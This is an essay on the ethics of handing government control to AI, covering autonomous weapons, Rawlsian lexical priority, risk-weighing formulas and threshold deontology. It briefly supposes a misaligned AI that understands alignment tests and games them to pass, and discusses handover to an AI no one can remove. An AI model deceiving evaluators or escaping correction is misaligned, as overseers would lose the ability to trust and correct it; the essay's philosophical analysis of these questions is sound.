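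Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would reduce people to data points and could not respect the value of a life, since they are not alive. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, leaving decisions to kill to machines damages both the dignity of the targets and the moral agency of the people who use the weapons. Here, at least, the right at stake clearly belongs to the person targeted, and whoever deployed the weapon would violate it.

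Heyns presents the opposing case fairly. Robots don't kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and they don't rape. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first to stay alive, while a robot can move closer and fire only after someone has fired at it. The robot's records could make later investigation easier. Supporters say the proper comparison is with how soldiers really behave, which is sometimes badly. Some even argue that if machines came to follow the laws of war better than people do, armies could have a duty to use them.

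Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers clearing a town would kill 50 civilians by mistake and machines would kill 20. Nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so each civilian is safer with the machines and might well choose them. Someone who objects to the machines on grounds of dignity has to tell these civilians that how the decision is made matters more than their better chance of surviving. That is hard to say to them, particularly since a frightened soldier firing at a shape in a doorway doesn't deliberate much either. Heyns's best answer is that people are at least capable of mercy, while machines built to meet the minimum legal standard would never do better than that.

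Heyns's other arguments don't support a side constraint. One is that governments may go to war more often if their own soldiers are safe, so that total deaths rise even if each war kills fewer people. This is a claim about consequences, and evidence could refute it. Another is that nobody may be legally responsible for what the machine does, but Heyns suggests remedies for that, such as assigning responsibility in advance and reviewing recordings of every lethal use. His 2013 remarks about machines' poor grasp of context also have less force against current AI. The dignity argument doesn't rely on any of these claims, so better technology wouldn't defeat it.

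### Nuclear launch and the Geneva talks

Governments have accepted human control most readily for nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no treaty text or means of verification. It is also weak evidence for a side constraint, because the weighing view supports the same policy. A mistaken launch could kill many millions of people, and automating the decision would give a government few benefits that it couldn't get in safer ways.

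Conventional weapons are a harder test, because armies expect advantages from autonomy. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for specific bans and restrictions by 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that they repeated the call in August 2026, describing "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line that the world was close to crossing.

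On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to making it binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a weapons convention that requires consensus, so any country could block an agreement. Three days later Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control.

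Many governments, then, are willing to write a constraint into law, but most of those that would have to give up the weapons are not. Their refusal suggests that a ban on ceding control would meet the most resistance from the countries with the most capable AI. Neither that refusal nor the support of 100 other governments shows whether the constraint is correct.

### From weapons to whole societies

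Heyns points out that a person assigned to supervise a weapon may have no real power to override its decisions, because the weapon decides in far less than a second, using information the supervisor can't examine. He counts such a weapon as fully autonomous. By the same reasoning, a minister who could formally veto a budget drawn up by an AI, but had no way to understand it, would have little control over public spending.

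The dignity argument is harder to transfer because it concerns the decision to kill a particular person. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* ties the core ethical concerns to weapons that target people directly. Most government work, such as setting tax rates or planning hospitals, doesn't involve choosing anyone to kill, although an AI that rationed scarce treatments would come closer.

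The two constraints also forbid different things. Heyns's bans delegating one kind of decision, even to a weapon that an army could withdraw the next morning. The constraint on ceding control allows a great deal of delegation but forbids making it permanent. A minister could therefore accept everything Heyns wrote about weapons and still sign version 1 of the alliance agreement, under which the AI runs health research and public spending. The minister would need Locke's argument or Pettit's to refuse version 2.

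## The case for lexical priority

Locke's and Pettit's arguments bear on whether a minister may sign control away. They are less useful for choosing between two policies that both leave people in control but carry slightly different risks of losing it. Lexical priority settles that choice because it ranks every option first by how safe it is for human control.

If *c* is the chance that people keep control and *b* is the number of lives saved, an option (*c*, *b*) ranks above (*c′*, *b′*) if *c* is greater than *c′*, or if *c* equals *c′* and *b* is greater than *b′*.

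### Rawls's priority of liberty

The best-known ranking of this kind is in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), which first appeared in 1971. John Rawls asks which principles of justice people would agree on if they didn't know what place in society they would have, and he argues for two. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and the political liberties. The second limits social and economic inequalities. The first has lexical priority, so a society has to satisfy it before considering the second. In Rawls's final wording, which the Pomona College handout *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reproduces, a society may restrict basic liberties "only for the sake of liberty", so it may not restrict them to speed up economic growth.

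In a later lecture, *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls, 1981), he adds that this holds even when the same people lose the liberty and gain from the greater efficiency. That case is close to version 2 of the alliance agreement, in which citizens lose control and get better hospitals. If an AI had permanent authority, voting could no longer change what the government did, so the political liberties would be worth very little. Rawls would presumably reject such an agreement if its only benefit were a richer society.

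Rawls had a practical reason for preferring to rank values rather than weigh them. People who balance liberty against wealth by intuition will balance them differently, and if they can't explain their weights, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". The governments in the alliance could have the same trouble. They might never agree on how many deaths would be as bad as a permanent loss of control, but they might agree to put control first.

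He limited the priority of liberty to "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society's culture, institutions and economy allow people to exercise their liberties. The economy needn't be especially advanced, and he thought the United States clearly qualified. A society that falls short may restrict liberties if it must to reach the point where everyone can enjoy them. A very poor country might use this proviso to justify giving an AI broad powers for a time. The proviso couldn't justify version 2, because a permanent transfer never leads to full liberty.

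Rawls also had doubts about lexical orders in general. He admitted that the idea "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment", and thought such an order could be a useful approximation in some important cases but could not be strictly correct.

### Control as the means of correcting mistakes

The main argument for ranking control first is that people need it to correct all their other mistakes. If the alliance keeps control and runs its hospitals badly, voters can replace the ministers, and the new ministers can change the policy. But if the alliance gives permanent authority to an AI whose aims are slightly wrong, nobody can correct the AI's later mistakes or reverse the decision to put it in charge.

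In Rawls's theory, the people choosing principles of justice think of themselves as free to change their ultimate aims, and they give priority to protecting that freedom. Societies change their aims too. A government that had locked in the best ideas of 1800 would have locked in much that people now find appalling.

This is a strong reason to value control, but it doesn't show that control has infinite priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the power to correct mistakes saves a million lives a year and that people would go on using it for 1,000 years. Losing it would then mean losing a billion lives, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it would mean losing 100,000 lives on average. Version 1 of the agreement saves 2 million, so signing would be better on this argument. If people would use the power for a million years, the average loss rises to 100 million lives and refusing would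 be better. The answer depends on an estimate of what control is worth, and a large enough benefit would change it, so this argument is a version of the weighing view that places a high value on control.

A defender could reply that the future may have no end, which would make the loss infinite. But infinite losses cause problems of their own, as a medical example below shows. The defender could instead hold that control matters apart from any mistakes it lets people correct. That may be true, but then the case rests on something like the rights that Nozick and Locke defended.

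Losing control is hard to reverse, but so are other losses, since the 2 million people whom the system could have saved will stay dead. Correcting mistakes also requires reliable information as well as control, so the same argument would give a free press infinite priority.

Rawls's own reasons don't fill the gap. He thought that once a society has met people's basic material needs, their interest in liberty takes precedence over getting richer. This is plausible for wealth but much less so for the patients in the alliance example, because someone dying of a curable disease still has a very urgent need, however rich the country is. So ranking control above economic growth is easier to defend than ranking it above lives.

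### How the ranking differs from a side constraint

Suppose the alliance must choose between policy A, which carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of permanently losing control, and policy B, which carries a risk of 1.1 in 10,000 but saves 2 million more lives. A's pair is (0.9999, 0) and B's is (0.99989, 2 million), so A ranks higher. By choosing A, the alliance gives up 2 million lives to reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. On the weighing view, that would be right only if losing control were worse than 200 billion deaths, which is more than 20 times the number of people now alive. Someone who accepts lexical priority doesn't need to compare losing control with any number of deaths, and would choose A even if B saved 2 billion more lives or the risks differed by one in a trillion.

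Someone who treats control as a side constraint would usually see no such difference between the policies. If running a risk of this size doesn't count as ceding control, the constraint permits both, and the alliance may choose B for the sake of the 2 million. If any risk at all breaks the constraint, it forbids both. A government that obeys a constraint can also spend the rest of its money and attention as it likes. Under lexical priority, making control safer is a goal, and the government never reaches a point where it has done enough.

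*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) shows how much money a goal with lexical priority can take up. Suppose no amount of lesser goods can make up for the loss of great art, as the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested about Mozart's music. A donor could relieve poverty or pay for people to train as artists. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so if every chance counts, all charitable money should go to art. Governments should perhaps do the same, after paying for the police, roads and other services that artists need.

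The alliance would be in the same position, because it could always use its hospital budget to hire another auditor, build another backup system or hold another drill in running the country without AI. Each of these would take priority over the hospitals as long as it lowered the risk of losing control even slightly, except where the hospitals themselves helped people stay in control.

Lexical priority is less rigid than an absolute constraint, though, when human extinction is at stake. An absolute constraint forbids ceding control even to prevent extinction. A believer in lexical priority could argue that extinction also ends human control, so humans lose control whether they cede it or refuse. Since the two options are tied on control, saving lives decides between them, and the right choice is to cede. Rigidity seems to me a mistake in this case, and lexical priority avoids it.

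Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a mathematical paper on preferences that rank one aim above another, compare three rules for handling a risk *R* and a cost *C*:

- **Constraint:** minimise *C*, provided that *R* is no greater than some limit *δ*.
- **Penalty:** minimise *C* + *λR*, where *λ* is the price of risk.
- **Lexicographic:** minimise *R*, and consider *C* only among options with the lowest *R*.

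In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a partly unsafe area. The penalty rule leads it to take a short cut through the unsafe part, while the lexicographic rule leads it to take the long way round. The constraint can lead to either route, depending on *δ*. In the alliance's case, *C* would be the number of lives the alliance fails to save, and *λ* would be the number of deaths equivalent to a permanent loss of control.

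### The mathematical costs

Economists and decision theorists often measure how good an outcome is with a single number, called its utility. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no such measure can represent a lexical order over two quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a function did assign a suitable number to every pair of control and other benefits. For any level of control *c*, it must give (*c*, 1) a higher number than (*c*, 0), which leaves a gap between the two. The gaps for different levels of control can't overlap, since every option with more control ranks above every option with less. Each gap contains a fraction, so every level of control would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

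The proof relies on *c* taking every value between 0 and 1. If governments could measure risk only in steps of one in a billion, and no policy could save more than 10 billion lives, the formula *b* + 10²⁰ × *c* would give the same ranking as lexical priority. One step of extra safety would add 100 billion to the total, more than any benefit could. Nobody could then tell from a government's choices whether it gave control infinite priority or just an enormous weight.

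Lexical priority also violates continuity, a standard axiom of rational choice. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. It is one of four axioms in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four will choose as if maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

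Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the best, people keep control and the AI saves 2 million lives. In the middle one, they keep control and it saves nobody. In the worst, they lose control. Under lexical priority, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worse than the middle one if it carries even the smallest chance of the worst. Without that chance, the option is better than the middle one, so no gamble between the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle outcome.

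The philosopher Martin Smith doubts that everyone must accept continuity. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, he notes that many people would never accept a risk of something terrible for a minor benefit, however small the risk. Yet people cross busy roads to buy a newspaper, and few of us think this irrational. Smith's observation is also about minor benefits, and saving 2 million lives isn't one.

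Smith uses a medical example to show why we cannot keep ordinary utility theory by giving the loss of control a value of minus infinity. A doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, whose chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously choose the last. But if the patient's death counts as an infinite loss, any positive chance of it is an infinite expected loss, so the three drugs are equally bad. Policies A and B would tie in the same way, so the alliance would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

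The most practical problem with lexical priority is that it counts other benefits only when two options are exactly equally safe, which almost never happens. Nearly every policy has some slight effect on whether people stay in control. A school curriculum affects how many citizens will be able to check an AI's work, and a hospital budget affects how many officials are well enough to do it. Rawls saw this problem and wrote that a lexical order works only if the higher principles set definite requirements that people can meet, because otherwise the lower ones never apply.

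### Using more than one number

The mathematician Melvin Hausner repaired the theory in 1954 by proving that people who satisfy the other three axioms, but not necessarily continuity, choose as if they had an expected utility made up of several numbers, which they compare in lexical order. Shakerinava and colleagues work out a simple case with one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe option. The first number is 0 for a safe outcome and −1 for the terrible one, and the second measures how good the safe outcomes are. Smith's three drugs then have first numbers of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor can choose the safest.

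This simple case treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. Someone who prefers rule by a kind AI to extinction would have to add another number to tell them apart.

Lexical priority has an advantage over a limit on risk when a government makes a series of decisions. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, the best plan under a limit may involve choosing at random, whereas a lexical ranking never requires this. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, one policy has no risk, and a more beneficial one has a risk of 2 in 10,000. A government could stay exactly within the limit by tossing a coin between them, but that would be a strange way to decide whether to put a whole society's control at risk.

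Hausner's theorem gives lexical priority a sound mathematical basis, but lexical priority remains just as demanding. The alliance must still choose policy A and give up the 2 million lives, and ties are as rare as before. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexical objectives suit only cases where people can't trade one aim for another, which may be uncommon. Smith goes further and would let people ignore some sufficiently small risks, as would Chad Lee-Stronach in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020).

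### Making control "secure enough"

The other repair is to set a level at which the higher value counts as fully satisfied. Rawls did this with liberty after the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised his book. The original principle gave each person a right to the "most extensive total system" of equal basic liberties. In the 1981 lecture, Rawls changed this to "a fully adequate scheme", which he said was "not drawn up so as to maximize anything".

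Rawls had two reasons for the change. He could find no sensible way to define a maximum, since it would be absurd to measure freedom of conscience by how often people affirm their beliefs. He also held that people have aims beyond exercising their liberties. Both reasons apply to control over AI. If ministers had to approve every prescription an AI wrote, they would have more control in one sense, but nobody would be better able to direct the society, and the ministers would have no time for anything else.

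Rawls also distinguished regulating a liberty from restricting it. A debate needs rules about who speaks when, and these don't reduce freedom of speech the way banning an opinion does. Similarly, a law requiring two officials to agree before shutting down a hospital's AI would regulate human control, while a law forbidding anyone to shut it down would take that control away.

Suppose the alliance decides that control is secure enough when the risk of permanently losing it is no more than 2 in 10,000. Policies A and B both meet this standard, so they tie on control, and the alliance can choose B and save the extra 2 million people. If no option meets the standard, the alliance should choose the safest one rather than treat them all as tied, because a tie would lead it to pick whichever option saved the most lives, however dangerous it was.

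The repaired ranking gives nearly the same answers as a side constraint that forbids risks above 2 in 10,000:

| Risks of the two policies (the second saves more lives) | Original lexical ranking | "Secure enough" ranking | Side constraint with the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 in 10,000 | Choose the first | Choose the second | Either is permitted |
| 1 and 3 in 10,000 | Choose the first | Choose the first | Only the first is permitted |
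| 3 and 4 in 10,000 | Choose the first | Choose the first | Neither is permitted |

Below the risk limit, a government may pursue other goods freely, but no benefit can justify exceeding it when a safer option is available. In this respect, the ranking works like a constraint. Rawls himself compared a lexical order to a series of goals, each of which people pursue only within the limits set by the earlier ones. Unlike a constraint, the ranking still guides the choice when every option is too risky, and it could favour ceding control in one country to keep it secure in two others.

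I think this is the most defensible form of lexical priority, but someone has to choose the standard. A limit of 1 in a million would be safer than 2 in 10,000, and the obvious reason not to choose it is that too many lives would be lost. If so, the alliance has already weighed control against lives in setting the standard, and has only promised not to do it again case by case. Rawls could answer that the standard for a liberty depends on what people need to exercise it, not on what must be given up for it. That works fairly well for freedom of speech, where one can list the laws and institutions it requires. It is much harder to see how to derive a figure such as 2 in 10,000 that way.

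## The case for weighing control against other goods

If the alliance has to compare control with lives to decide how much risk is acceptable, it could make the same comparison openly in every case, as supporters of weighing recommend. They may value control very highly, but mostly for what it does for people, and they think a government that lets 2 million patients die owes those patients a better justification than that a rule required it.

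### The state as a service provider

The best-known recent defence of giving AI control is *Against Against Handover*, the October 2026 essay by Scott Alexander that Teslo criticises. Alexander treats the state as a service provider, to be judged by how well it keeps the peace, builds roads and pays for hospitals. Few people feel less free when a better company takes over their water supply. Someone who thinks of government in the same way has little reason to insist on human ministers if an AI would do the job better.

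Alexander, as Parekh explains, distinguishes being willing to hand control to AI from wanting AI to replace humanity, though critics often confuse the two. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even against human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. His argument belongs to the weighing view because it allows people to give up control for other things they want.

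Alexander describes several versions of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name recalls Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed elected governments several times. An AI guardian like this could leave ordinary politics to people and step in only when they broke certain basic rules. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. Someone who weighs control against other goods would assess each arrangement separately, since losing control of the police is a smaller loss than losing control of everything.

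Alexander seems to favour the last version, the godlike AI that Teslo objects to, but only if people first "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. Zhou rejects this conclusion but also describes it as conditional on an AI having godlike benevolence as well as godlike intelligence. So one can agree with Alexander and still oppose handing control to any existing AI.

How much the condition protects people depends on how good the tests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of the AIs a lab might build is misaligned, that the lab's tests catch 99 percent of those, and that every aligned AI passes. Out of 10,000 AIs, 9,000 aligned ones and 10 misaligned ones would pass, so an AI that passed would have about a 1 in 900 chance of being misaligned. To lower that chance to 1 in 10,000, the tests would have to miss fewer than one misaligned AI in a thousand, which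 would be very hard to achieve, particularly if a misaligned AI understood the tests and tried to pass them.

The comparison with a water company also leaves out the regulator, which can hear complaints from customers who dislike the new company and can take away the company's licence. Under version 2 of the alliance agreement, nobody would have that power over the AI. Alexander's condition is supposed to make that power unnecessary, so the argument relies heavily on the condition.

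### How many people in the field agree

Williams wrote in October that handoverism was mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has a lot of influence on AI safety organisations and on Anthropic. In November, Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the big labs held some version of the view, and that the share was higher among people in core roles at those labs.

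Teslo's estimate is weak evidence because she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before and based it on talking to people there, not on a survey. A newcomer is also more likely to remember the person who calmly expects an AI god than the one who has no strong opinion. Williams supports his own claim by citing her figure as the share of people who support handover. But according to Parekh, Teslo was describing a range of people, some of whom welcome a benevolent superintelligence while others are resigned to it as a way to avoid something worse.

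People who expect handover, or are resigned to it, may not choose it if there were a good alternative. Parekh counts Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who expect a "handoff", and Elon Musk among the resigned. Musk worried in 2015 that people would end up as AI's pet Labradors and now accepts that outcome.

Some prominent researchers openly disagree with handover. Besides Jan Leike, Mowshowitz names Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI. In Barak's plan, aligned systems would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world, though he thinks the field is not on course to achieve this. Williams adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. Teslo and Williams have shown that supporters are easy to find in San Francisco, but nobody has shown what share of the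 field they make up.

### The argument from safer drivers

Many people who would never support an AI god accept the same argument on a smaller scale. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for the robotaxi company Waymo, examined 56.7 million miles driven by its cars without a human driver. They found 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than expected from human drivers in the same places. If that advantage holds elsewhere, insisting on human drivers means accepting many avoidable deaths.

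Waiting for a better machine can also cause deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars on US roads once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, partly because the cars improve faster once they are in use. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

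People who would weigh control against other goods extend this argument to government. If an AI could allocate a health budget so that fewer patients died, they would compare ministers who kept the job to a driver who refused to hand over to a safer self-driving system. The forgone benefits could be very large. Dario Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, so if a treatment that prevented 1 percent of those deaths arrived a year earlier because of AI, about 600,000 people would be saved.

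Amodei, who says he does not want AI to govern, would resist the step from letting AI drive cars to letting it serve as a minister. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, he regards driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software from start to finish as tasks that people can automate without letting AI run society.

There are two good reasons to stop where he does. A regulator can take a faulty car off the road, so the benefits of self-driving cars come with almost no risk of permanently losing control. Engineers could also show that the cars were safer by counting their small mistakes over millions of miles, but a society that permanently hands its government to an AI gets only one trial. The car example shows how large the benefits of delegation may be, but not how bad it would be to lose control permanently.

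### The break-even formula

The weigher's rule for combining these two things is short. Let *B* be the benefit of an agreement and *p* the chance that it leads to a permanent loss of control, with *L*, as before, standing for how bad that loss would be. The alliance should sign if

*B* > *p* × *L*.

If *B* is measured in lives and *L* in deaths, the break-even value of *L* is *B* divided by *p*, and the alliance should refuse if *L* is higher. This calculation gave the figure of 20 billion for version 1. It assumes that benefits to different people can be added together, which some philosophers deny.

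| Chance of permanently losing control | Break-even *L* when the benefit is 2 million lives |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 (version 1) | 20 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 200 million |
| 1 in 10 | 20 million |
| Certain (version 2) | 2 million |

Someone who thinks losing control would be as bad as a billion deaths should therefore sign if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and refuse if it is 1 in 100. If experts disagree about the risk, the alliance should use the average of their estimates, which will depend mostly on the highest ones. When half the experts say 1 in 10,000 and half say 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 200, and the break-even value falls to roughly 400 million deaths.

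*B* must be the benefit over the best alternative, not over doing nothing. If a narrower system that only reads medical scans would save 1.9 million people with no risk to control, the full agreement would save only 100,000 more. The alliance should then refuse the agreement if losing control would be worse than a billion deaths. Someone who weighs control against other goods may reject many proposals for this reason.

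The alliance could also delay signing for five years of safety research. If that research would cut the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and 500,000 patients would die in the meantime, waiting is right only for someone who puts *L* above 10 billion.

### Models of growth and extinction

Economists and philosophers have built more detailed models of this kind, with extinction or death as the loss. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but also carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good, after which incomes stay level and the danger ends.

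Each extra year of AI makes people richer but puts their lives at risk, so when to stop depends on how much they value being alive compared with being richer. Jones measures this by dividing the value of a year of life by a year's consumption, and sets the ratio at about 6 for people today. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have a more pleasant life to lose. Society should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that is 10.

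How quickly it gets there depends on how fast extra income loses its value:

- If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling adds the same amount, the ratio climbs by 0.1 a year. Society runs the AI for 40 years and becomes about 55 times richer, but accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way.
- If extra income loses its value faster, so that wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling, society stops after four and a half years. It is then 57 percent richer and has accepted a risk of about 4 percent.

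Economists can defend either assumption, and the choice between them changes the acceptable risk about eightfold. If there is a ceiling on wellbeing, then on the same numbers even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so people should refuse that wealth if it came with more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

The result changes if AI lengthens lives, because people are then accepting a risk of death in exchange for a longer life. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year and people discount the future by 1 percent a year. A life is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 discounted years. If AI halves the death rate, a life is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. People should accept up to a 25 percent chance of extinction for that gain, even if they get no richer. Jones similarly concludes that the acceptable risk can be a quarter or more when AI greatly reduces mortality.

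His 2025 follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, examines how much people should pay to make AI safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, based on how much people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending about 5 percent of national income each year could be worthwhile, provided the money removes the risk. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the cases he models, the best policy is to spend at least 1 percent of national income a year, even if nobody cares about future generations. Weighing safety against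 other goods can therefore support far more spending on caution than governments have made so far.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives AI much more generous odds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die of something. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy young adult and live about 1,400 years. Building it lengthens their lives on average if

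(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is now the chance that everyone dies. The inequality holds for any *p* below about 97 percent. With a more modest gain, from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom's fuller models allow for people who care less about the distant future or get less from each extra year of life. They also assume that safety improves over time, which makes some delay worthwhile. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

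All of this counts only people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that if people who could live in the future count equally, lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two answers differ mostly because of whom he counts. Anyone who uses the 97 percent figure to measure what caution gives up is leaving out every future generation.

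### When everyone survives

Neither Jones nor Bostrom puts a price on losing control while everyone stays alive. Extinction ends all the good things in a life, whereas people under AI rule might keep most of them. Let *s* be the share of a life's value that a person loses by living under an AI that nobody can remove. If AI rule is the only thing that can go wrong, and people still live 1,400 years, Bostrom's condition becomes

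(1 − *p* × *s*) × 1,400 > 40.

When *s* is one half, this holds even if *p* is 100 percent. People would get the equivalent of 700 good years instead of 40, so they should accept the certainty of permanent AI rule. The model leads to this conclusion because it measures everything in years of life for the people who live them and does not include any claim to self-government.

Applying the formula to the alliance requires estimating *s* and deciding whose lives count. Suppose the alliance has a billion citizens and counts only people now alive. Version 2 saves 2 million lives, or 0.2 percent of the population, so signing is better only if AI rule harms each citizen less than losing 0.2 percent of a life would. That is about two months of an 80-year life, or about two weeks if the typical patient would gain only 20 more years. Many people would give up two months of life to keep their country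 self-governing, so many weighers should refuse version 2.

For version 1, the same method favours signing. The break-even value is 20 billion deaths, but the alliance has only a billion citizens, so the loss can't be that large unless AI rule is far worse than death or later generations count too. If each citizen in every generation lost a tenth of a life's value, the loss would take 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, to reach 20 billion. A weigher who wants to refuse version 1 therefore has to count people not yet born, or value self-government regardless of how it affects anyone's life. Counting later generations is harder in version 2, because a permanent AI might also go on saving lives after the first 20 years.

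Alexander would presumably set *s* close to zero for an aligned AI, or below zero if people led better lives under it. For him, almost all the danger is that the AI might turn out to be misaligned. With the 1 in 900 chance of that from the testing example, version 2 would be worth signing only if rule by a misaligned AI were less bad than 1.8 billion deaths. If such an AI would kill all 8 billion people now alive, then by Alexander's own reasoning, the alliance should refuse to sign or find much better tests.

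### Whether *L* can have a number

Critics say that nobody can defend any particular value of *L*. Jones can at least look at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, but there is no market for permanent self-government, and survey answers about how many deaths would be as bad as losing it would probably range from none to infinity. A formula that gives a precise answer from a made-up number may be worse than no formula, because officials will tend to believe the answer.

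The weigher replies that every policy implies a number anyway. If the alliance refuses version 1 to preserve control, it acts as if losing control were at least as bad as 20 billion deaths. Leaving the number unstated makes it easier for a government to contradict itself. Suppose the alliance refuses version 1 but also declines to buy a backup system that would lower an existing risk of losing control by 1 in 10,000, because the same money could save 1,000 people in hospital. The second decision implies that *L* is below 10 million. If the alliance had signed the agreement and bought the backup, its overall risk would have been about the same as before, and 1,999,000 more people would have lived.

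This argument is powerful against someone who cares about both control and lives but hasn't compared them, and weaker against someone who refuses on principle. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some goods can't be measured against each other, and that refusing to put a price on a friend is part of being a friend. An economist could still calculate a price from how often the person turns down paid work to see the friend, but that price wouldn't explain why the person refuses to end the friendship for cash. Likewise, a minister who refuses version 2 because the power isn't theirs to give away has not estimated *L*. An economist could calculate an estimate from the refusal, but that wouldn't reveal a mistake in the minister's reasoning.

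Weighers don't need an exact figure, though. Someone who is sure only that *L* lies between 100 million and 5 billion deaths should sign version 1 and refuse version 2. If the range runs from 5 billion to 500 billion, the formula gives no clear answer for version 1. A weigher would then do better to try to lower *p* than to estimate *L* more precisely, since more testing and better ways of shutting the system down could reduce the risk, while no experiment will reveal the value of *L*.

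## Thresholds and firm rules as middle positions

Many people would refuse to cede control to save 2 million lives but would cede it to prevent human extinction. Absolutists would find this position too flexible, but the people who hold it may also dislike treating control as just another good to be traded. Some of them accept threshold deontology, which keeps the constraint in force until the stakes are high enough. Others weigh the benefits and harms once, when choosing a policy, and then treat the policy as unbreakable.

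### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article, *Torture and the Balance of Evils*. He wanted a very high threshold for torturing an innocent person, and he thought that few, if any, of the decisions Israeli interrogators actually faced would reach it. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) describes an image that Moore took from Joseph Raz, in which water can rise behind a dam for a long time and does no damage until it spills over the top.

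A fixed threshold can be written as a number of lives saved, *T*, and a sliding one as a multiple, *k*, of the harm done.

Suppose that *T* is 1 million lives and *k* is 10. Suppose also that permanent AI rule harms each citizen by 0.05 percent of a life's value, or about two weeks of life. For an alliance of a billion people, as in version 2 of the agreement, the harm adds up to 500,000 lives. The table compares the alliance with a town that is considering a similar agreement.

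| | Harm done, in lives | Benefit needed, fixed threshold | Benefit needed, sliding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town of 100,000 people | 50 | 1 million | 500 |
| Alliance of 1 billion people | 500,000 | 1 million | 5 million |

Version 2 saves 2 million people, so the governments could sign under the fixed threshold but not under the sliding one. The fixed threshold gives an absurd answer for the town. The alliance could sign to save one citizen in a thousand, but the town, which has fewer than a million inhabitants, could never sign to save its own people, even if all of them would otherwise die.

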